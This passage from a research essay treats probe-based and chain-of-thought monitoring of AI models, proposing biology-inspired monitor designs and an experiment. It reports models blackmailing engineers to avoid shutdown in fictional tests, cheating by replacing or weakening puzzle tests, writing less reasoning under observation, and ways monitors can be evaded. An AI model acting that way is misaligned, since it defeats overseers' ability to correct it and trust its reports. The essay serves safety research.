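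The probes still worked after training. The monitoring probes caught 62 percent of the untrained model's false claims and 61 percent of the trained model's, but the reward never included their scores, so the probes that did supply the reward are a better test. When Prasad and colleagues used those probes to choose the best of 32 attempted corrections, the chosen response successfully dealt with a false claim about 55 percent of the time, whether the probes read the activations of the original model or the trained one.

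This is the best evidence here that a probe can shape a model's behavior and remain usable. But during training, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma, just as the lie detector had read the original Llama. Prasad and colleagues chose this setup to make evasion harder, and they say further training might still produce it. Training also lasted only 360 steps and changed word predictions very little, so the model's encoding had little opportunity to change.

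Activations for corrections written by the trained model formed clearer clusters than activations for those written by the untrained one, but all the activations came from feeding the text into the original Gemma. The clusters therefore show that the trained model wrote differently, but not whether it represented false claims differently.

### When the detector stops applying

A probe can stop measuring what it was built to measure even if the model does not try to evade it. *PAIR* (2026) studied probes that estimate whether a model's answer is correct in tasks with many steps. If an earlier step contained a mistake, the probes tended to measure whether the next step agreed with the model's earlier beliefs rather than whether it was right. A reward based on these probes would discourage the model from correcting itself. The paper proposes keeping the original probe, treating its output as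 a measure of consistency, and adding a correction based on the model's attention patterns.

The problem in *PAIR* came from a change in the text the model was working with and did not require any change in the model's weights. A falling correlation between a probe and its target therefore isn't enough to show that training selected for evasion, since ordinary drift in the encoding can also lower the correlation.

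Researchers using probes as rewards have mostly avoided retraining the detector as the model changes, even though that is the obvious response, so their experiments don't test an arms race. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026), which rewards answers that stay faithful to retrieved documents, also keeps its detector fixed to make training more stable.

### A better score on one test

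The distinction between a local fix and a broader change also applies when developers train on behavior. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up on tests that put AI models in fictional ethical dilemmas. In some, models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training older Claude models on cases like those in a test for misbehavior improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehavior on the test to about zero, although the test put the model itself in the dilemma. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

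The experiment used no probe, and a behavioral test can't show whether an encoding is local or distributed. The result is still relevant because it shows how narrow a successful change can be. If researchers had looked only at the test score, training on similar cases would have seemed to solve a problem that the audits still found.

### Why written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor

Many monitors read a model's written reasoning. In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI describes monitorability as the extent to which this reasoning contains "incriminating information about the model's misbehavior".

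In late 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, especially when they reasoned at length. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for Astra, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute found a broader decline across its own tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

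One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. Phoenix Tech's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, says Astra solved, without written working, math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about 6 minutes. If a model can work out a harmful plan this way, its written reasoning may show no sign of the plan, even if nobody penalized it for revealing such plans.

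Newer models are also better at leaving out particular content when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave the models explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often they leave things out unprompted.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) traced these two abilities to different parts of training at OpenAI. Models that predicted text better before reinforcement learning could do more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

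Researchers haven't settled whether reinforcement learning increases or decreases models' control over their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that this control increased with model size but decreased with more training after the initial stage. The later finding was that reinforcement learning can increase it. Both results could be true if the effect depends on the model or the type of training.

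None of these causes requires a monitor's verdict to affect the weights. The models rely less on reasoning that people can read, a little like the simulated hosts that stopped relying on a signal parasites could disrupt. But parasites caused the change in the hosts, while better text prediction seems to be enough to cause much of the change in language models.

Monitoring may still contribute. Developers might use a monitor to filter one model's outputs and train the next model on what remains. Training on model-written text would then pass on the monitor's influence too. Another possible cause is the accidental grading of reasoning at OpenAI and Anthropic. After OpenAI's investigation, a reviewer at Redwood Research still had about a fifth of the extra concern that OpenAI's accident would otherwise have caused.

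Models can also react to monitoring even if training did not select for it. Phoenix Tech reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. The controlled comparison described earlier would therefore need to test both groups of models under the same instructions. Both groups would also need to be able to solve equally hard problems without writing out their reasoning. Otherwise, a difference in capability could be mistaken for an effect of monitoring.

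Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes monitorability an explicit training objective. Training on a monitor's verdict can therefore encourage readable reasoning, if developers reward reasoning for being informative and not just for being free of suspicious content.

### Local changes and distributed encodings

None of these results shows that a monitor caused a network to adopt a more distributed encoding. In the lie-detector experiment, the evasion appeared in the text, and many of the lies could still be detected with a lower threshold. Prasad and colleagues found that behavior improved and that reward probes worked as well on the trained model as on the original. *Teaching Claude Why* found that an improvement on one test could fail to carry over to others. These results look more like small changes that satisfy the training signal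 than like a general increase in complexity.

It is weak evidence against distributed encodings, however, because neither probe experiment rewarded the model for changing its own activations. Both took their readings from a frozen copy of the original model, so the pressure that the biological analogy requires was mostly absent. The old reward probes still worked after training, which makes a large change in what they read unlikely but doesn't rule out extra copies of the same information elsewhere in the network. Neither experiment compared new linear and nonlinear probes on models trained with and without the detector, a test that could have revealed a combinatorial code like the exclusive-or.

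The decline in monitorable reasoning doesn't fill this gap. It shows that a network can do more of its work internally, where people can't read it directly, but a calculation that never appears in the text could still have a simple internal encoding that a probe might read easily.

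## What the biology suggests for designing and testing monitors

If a monitor is like an immune system and the model is like a pathogen, developers could look for features that immune systems detect and pathogens have trouble changing.

### Molecules a microbe can't easily give up

Plants detect flagellin, the protein in bacterial tails (flagella), with a receptor called FLS2 that binds to a stretch of 22 amino acids. In one well-studied bacterium, mutations in this stretch that evade the receptor also impair swimming (Russ, Saha and colleagues, 2026, *Specialization of independently acquired flagellar FliC proteins in plant-associated Sphingomonas*). The stretch also varies little. *Natural variation of immune epitopes reveals intrabacterial antagonism* reports only 254 versions in 4,228 genomes of plant-associated bacteria.

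Bacteria can get around this constraint by dividing the work. Some strains of *Sphingomonas*, a common and mostly harmless plant bacterium, have two flagellins, only one of which sets off the plant's immune response. When Russ and colleagues deleted each gene in turn from one strain, the undetected flagellin alone was enough for normal swimming, and the detectable one alone was enough for attaching to roots and colonizing the plant. At the front of a swimming population, the gene for the undetected flagellin was about 189 times as active as the other. Other bacteria avoid detection by switching their flagella off. *Brucella*, for example, turns down its flagellar genes during infection (*To Move or Not to Move*).

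By analogy, a monitor should be harder to evade if it reads something the model's task requires. Suppose training shifts a network's activations a distance $s$ along the probe's direction, which lowers the monitor's score by $s$ but raises the task loss by $cs^2/2$. If the score has weight $\lambda$ in the loss, the best shift is the one that minimizes

$$\frac{cs^2}{2}-\lambda s, \qquad\text{which is}\qquad s=\frac{\lambda}{c}.$$

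If the task depends ten times as strongly on the direction a probe reads, the shift is a tenth as large. Researchers could test this by training matched networks against two equally accurate probes, one that detects a property the task requires and one that detects a property that merely accompanies it. The second probe should fail sooner.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a network can change an encoding and the layers that read it at the same time. If training rotates the activations $h$ by a matrix $R$ and changes the next layer's weights from $W$ to $WR^{-1}$, the next layer receives

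$$WR^{-1}Rh = Wh,$$

exactly as before. The task then needs the information but not the direction, so $c$ can fall to nearly zero. Developers could freeze the later layers to keep the constraint, though this would also limit what the network can learn.

### Guards that detect damage

Some plant receptors detect what a parasite does to the plant's own proteins, not the parasite itself. *Guards and decoys* (Malik and Bliska, 2025) traces this "guard hypothesis" to a 2001 proposal by Dangl and Jones. In *Arabidopsis*, a receptor called RPS2 guards the protein RIN4. The bacterium *Pseudomonas syringae* cuts RIN4 by injecting AvrRpt2, the protein from Tsuda and colleagues' experiment. When guards detect such a change, they set off a defense that often kills the infected cell (Campbell, 2026, *A guardian angel*). A mutation that disguises AvrRpt2 therefore doesn't help the bacterium if the protein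 still cuts RIN4.

A second guard, RPM1, detects a different change to RIN4, which two other bacterial proteins cause. But *The Role of Proteases in the Virulence of Plant Pathogenic Bacteria* reports that in plants without RPS2, cutting RIN4 also suppresses the response to those two proteins. Both guards depend on RIN4, so an attack that one guard fails to detect can disable the other.

Guards can also respond when there is no parasite. Plants without RIN4 die as embryos, but *Constitutive Negative Regulation of R Proteins in Arabidopsis* notes that they survive if they also lack RPS2. Crossbreeding can also trigger a guard from one parent by pairing it with a mismatched protein from the other. Breeders have long known this autoimmune reaction as hybrid necrosis (*Cooperation and Conflict in the Plant Immune System*). Newer work suggests that RPS2 does more than check whether RIN4 is present.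 *RIN4 fragments released by AvrRpt2 promote NDR1-dependent activation of RPS2* finds that when AvrRpt2 cuts RIN4, one of the resulting fragments helps activate RPS2.

A monitor can likewise check for the effects of misbehavior. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on arithmetic puzzles, and the model returned both a solution and the code to test it. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing a rule from the test, or changing the puzzle to an easier one. A monitor that looks for replaced tests misses the other two. Running the solution against an untouched copy of the test catches all three.

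The biology suggests that when a new kind of cheating appears, monitors that detect effects should lose less accuracy than monitors that detect causes, if both did equally well on the old kinds. This advantage exists only where developers can recognize a bad outcome, and some harmful actions have no visible effect for a long time. Hybrid necrosis suggests that developers should also measure false alarms after every update to the model, because a monitor fitted to the old version may no longer match the new one.

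### Decoys

A decoy resembles a parasite's target but has no other known function. The *Arabidopsis* protein PBS1 resembles immune proteins that the bacterial protein AvrPphB cuts. When AvrPphB cuts PBS1 instead, a receptor called RPS5 starts an immune response. In *Tricked or trapped*, Paulus and van der Hoorn (2018) call this kind of decoy "bait" because it reveals the attack without necessarily protecting the real target. *Hybrid Incompatibility of the Plant Immune System* describes an experiment in which infected plants with a working RPS5 scored 9.6 to 32 percent higher on a measure of lifetime fitness than those without it.

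A decoy fails if the parasite can tell it from the real target, and Del Giudice lists avoiding decoys among parasites' likely responses. Parasites may also use decoys of their own. Paulus and van der Hoorn describe shortened bacterial proteins that suppress detection of the full-length versions, possibly by occupying the plant's receptor without activating it.

The closest equivalent for an AI model is a planted opportunity to misbehave, such as a fake password. Developers could estimate how long such bait will work by training a classifier on the model's activations to distinguish planted opportunities from real ones. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably isn't treating the two differently. If it does much better, training that penalizes the model for taking the bait could teach it to misbehave only when the opportunity is real.

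### Monitors that fail for different reasons

These defenses have different weaknesses, which is a reason to combine them. The stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* has a flagellin that the human receptor TLR5 doesn't detect. But according to *Helicobacter pylori Pathogen-Associated Molecular Patterns*, parts of the apparatus the bacterium uses to inject proteins into cells do activate TLR5.

Suppose each of two monitors misses a fraction $q$ of bad actions, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. The fraction that both miss is

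$$q^2+\rho\,q(1-q).$$

If two monitors each miss 10 percent of evasions, both miss 1 percent when their failures are independent, 5.5 percent when the correlation is 0.5, and 10 percent when they always fail together. Two probes trained on the same labels and layer may be like the two immune receptors that guard the plant protein RIN4. The correlation can also rise during training, so researchers should train a model against one monitor and then count how many of the new evasions the other monitors also miss.

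These proposals are only suggestive. Plants can't keep a receptor out of an arms race and use it later as an independent test, as developers can with a monitor. Microbes also can't calculate which change would best evade a receptor, as gradient descent can for a monitor. *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes* does support the general principle, since in its models a host can keep its microbes under control only if something limits how they can evolve in response. Developers would have to show that a similar limit applies to the network they are monitoring.

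### Building networks that stay localized

Developers could also try to make networks easier to monitor from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this by forcing most of a language model's weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each unit then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many units.

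The models learned to predict Python code. For simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 parts and 9 connections.

Another circuit computed how deeply nested a list was by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long enough list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake, and it did. The same attack also worked on ordinary models of similar ability. A circuit that people can read is therefore easier to attack, as expected under the defensive hypothesis.

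Most connections remain hard to explain even in sparse models. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write short descriptions of when each weight matters, then tested the descriptions on new text. The descriptions held up reliably for 15 and 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights sampled in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary ones.

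Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and think they will probably never match the most capable models. They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones, perhaps by training a sparse model to imitate how a larger model handles a narrow subject such as deception.

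Gradient routing requires far fewer resources. It lets developers choose which weights each training example can change. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, with the digits 0 to 4 routed to one half and 5 to 9 to the other. New decoders trained on the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9 but not 0 to 4. This is good evidence that the information was localized, since a new decoder could have found it even if it were encoded differently.

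Routing can also affect related examples that nobody labeled. When Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single activation in a language model, that activation also became associated with words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon". Their largest model had 0.7 billion weights.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a version of this method to confine knowledge of biology to a removable part of a model with 254 million weights. This slowed training on other subjects by about 6 percent. After they removed that part, restoring the model's performance on biology took 92 million words and word fragments of further training, compared with 13 million for a method that suppresses knowledge after training. But strictly filtering the training data worked equally well by this measure. In separate experiments with models of 8 to 64 million weights, larger models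 leaked less of the unwanted knowledge into the rest of the network.

### Routing a monitor's verdict

Ward and colleagues combined routing with a monitor during reinforcement learning. They added two sets of new weights to a model, one to keep and one to discard. If $g_i$ is the gradient from attempt $i$, and $M_i$ is 1 when the monitor flags that attempt and 0 otherwise, the main updates are proportional to

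$$\sum_i(1-M_i)\,g_i \quad\text{(keep)}, \qquad \sum_i(1+M_i)\,g_i \quad\text{(discard)}.$$

Flagged attempts therefore change only the weights that the developers will delete. The monitor doesn't alter any attempt's reward, so avoiding detection brings no extra reward.

On the arithmetic puzzles, the monitor caught only replaced tests. When Ward and colleagues penalized flagged attempts, the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B stopped replacing tests but removed a rule from the test in about 26 percent of attempts. With routing, it cheated in up to 38 percent of attempts during training, but almost never after they deleted the extra weights. In a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, its success rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When they deleted the extra weights after training without routing, the model still cheated in about 22 percent of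 attempts, so routing contributed to the drop in cheating.

Routing doesn't entirely remove the monitor's influence, because undetected cheating still changes the weights that developers keep. On the puzzles, the detectable way of cheating seems to have worked so well that the model rarely discovered other ways. Routing could fail if undetected cheating were frequent and very different from the detected kind. Models trained with routing also often did worse on the intended task than models trained with a penalty.

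The method has worked on a model with 32 billion weights, but only in supervised training on fixed examples. In that experiment, Ward and colleagues trained one model per method and tested each on 99 tasks.

### Modules from changing goals and wiring costs

Evolution can sometimes produce localized functions without anyone assigning them, as it did when Kashtan and Alon alternated the goals of simulated logic networks. Some animals also have fixed control points, such as the single gene that Shin and MacCarthy say determines whether stickleback fish have pelvic spines. Developers could try to localize functions in neural networks by alternating between related training goals, but simulations have had mixed results, so this may not work.

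A limit on wiring might also encourage modules. Connecting each of 200 units to every unit, including itself, takes 40,000 links, while two separate groups of 100 take only 20,000. But routing connections through a hub, as in a bow-tie network, also saves links, so a limit on wiring can centralize a network instead. A hub would be a convenient place both to put a probe and to attack.

### Should interpretability signals enter training?

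People who want to keep monitors out of training argue that a monitor provides independent evidence only if the model has never been rewarded for satisfying it. OpenAI's policy against grading written reasoning protects one such source of evidence, and Ward and colleagues' penalty shows how a model can learn what a monitor misses. Supporters of training on these signals reply that a monitor used only for testing can reveal a problem without fixing it, and that retraining a model until it passes also selects for passing.

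The case for training on interpretability signals is that they can target behavior that is hard to judge from outputs, and they take few resources to use. Prasad and colleagues' reward probes are the best example so far. Skeptics can reply that those probes read a frozen copy of the model, so the experiment barely tested whether the model's own activations would change to satisfy them. Neel Nanda worries more about frequently retrained probes than frozen ones, which is a reason to train only against frozen probes, if developers train against probes at all.

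Ward and colleagues, who include a researcher at Anthropic, take a middle position. They recommend weighing "the risks from monitor-exploiting policies against the benefits of more effective learning", and suggest using some monitors for rewards and others for routing. They acknowledge that they chose settings where penalties fail and didn't measure how often penalties fail in practice.

The stronger argument is for keeping at least one good monitor out of both the reward and the routing. Developers can add it to training later, but once they have trained a model against it, it is no longer an independent check on that model. The held-out monitor should also differ from the monitors used in training, or it may fail along with them.

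### An experiment to test the main prediction

Researchers could test whether monitoring makes representations more distributed by training three groups of small language models from the same checkpoint, on the same data in the same order. The first group would have no monitor. In the second, a probe would read the activations without affecting training. In the third, the probe's score would be part of the loss, and the gradient would pass through the activations of the model being trained rather than those of a frozen copy.

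If the first two groups differ by more than rounding errors despite matching random seeds, the monitor's readings are probably leaking into training. In the third group, half the models would train against a fixed probe and half against a probe retrained every 100 steps, each at three penalty strengths. With ten seeds per condition, the experiment needs 80 runs, plus the controls described earlier, such as a penalty from a probe for an unrelated property.

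The task must require the monitored information. For example, the model could read a story and answer questions that depend on which character is lying, while the probe tries to detect the liar. A model that discarded this information would answer incorrectly, so it couldn't evade the probe that way without raising its task loss.

The five kinds of distributed representation call for different measurements:

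| Kind | Measurement | Expected effect of a retrained linear probe in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Spare copies | How well single units and small random samples reveal the property | Little change, since a linear probe can read copies |
| Spread direction | How evenly the property's direction is spread over the units | Little change, for the same reason |
| Superposition | The number of features per dimension and how much their directions overlap | Possibly more |
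| Combinatorial code | How much better a new nonlinear probe does than a new linear one | A wider gap |
| Moving encoding | How quickly an old probe loses accuracy | Faster loss than in the unmonitored models |

In the final phase, all the models would train without the monitor for as long as the original phase lasted. Robustness in Salathé and Soyer's simulations sometimes outlasted the parasites, but persistence would be less informative in a network, because the loss may not push the network back to its old encoding once the penalty is gone. Half the final runs should therefore use weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights that do little for the task, much as deletions removed unneeded proteins in the simulations. A complicated encoding that survived weight decay would probably have become useful for the task or hard to undo by small steps.

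The hypothesis makes its clearest prediction about the combinatorial code. If the gap between nonlinear and linear probes typically varies by 3 percentage points between seeds, the difference between two groups of ten has a standard error of about

$$3\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{10}}\approx1.3 \text{ points},$$

so the experiment could detect an effect of roughly 4 points.

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis would be that the retrained probe's score in the loss falls, the models still answer correctly, and new linear probes read the property as well as they do in the unmonitored models. This would mean that training made only local changes, even under the conditions most favorable to a complicated code. If the result held at every penalty strength and in larger models with room for more elaborate encodings, researchers should stop expecting this kind of monitoring to make networks harder to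 interpret.
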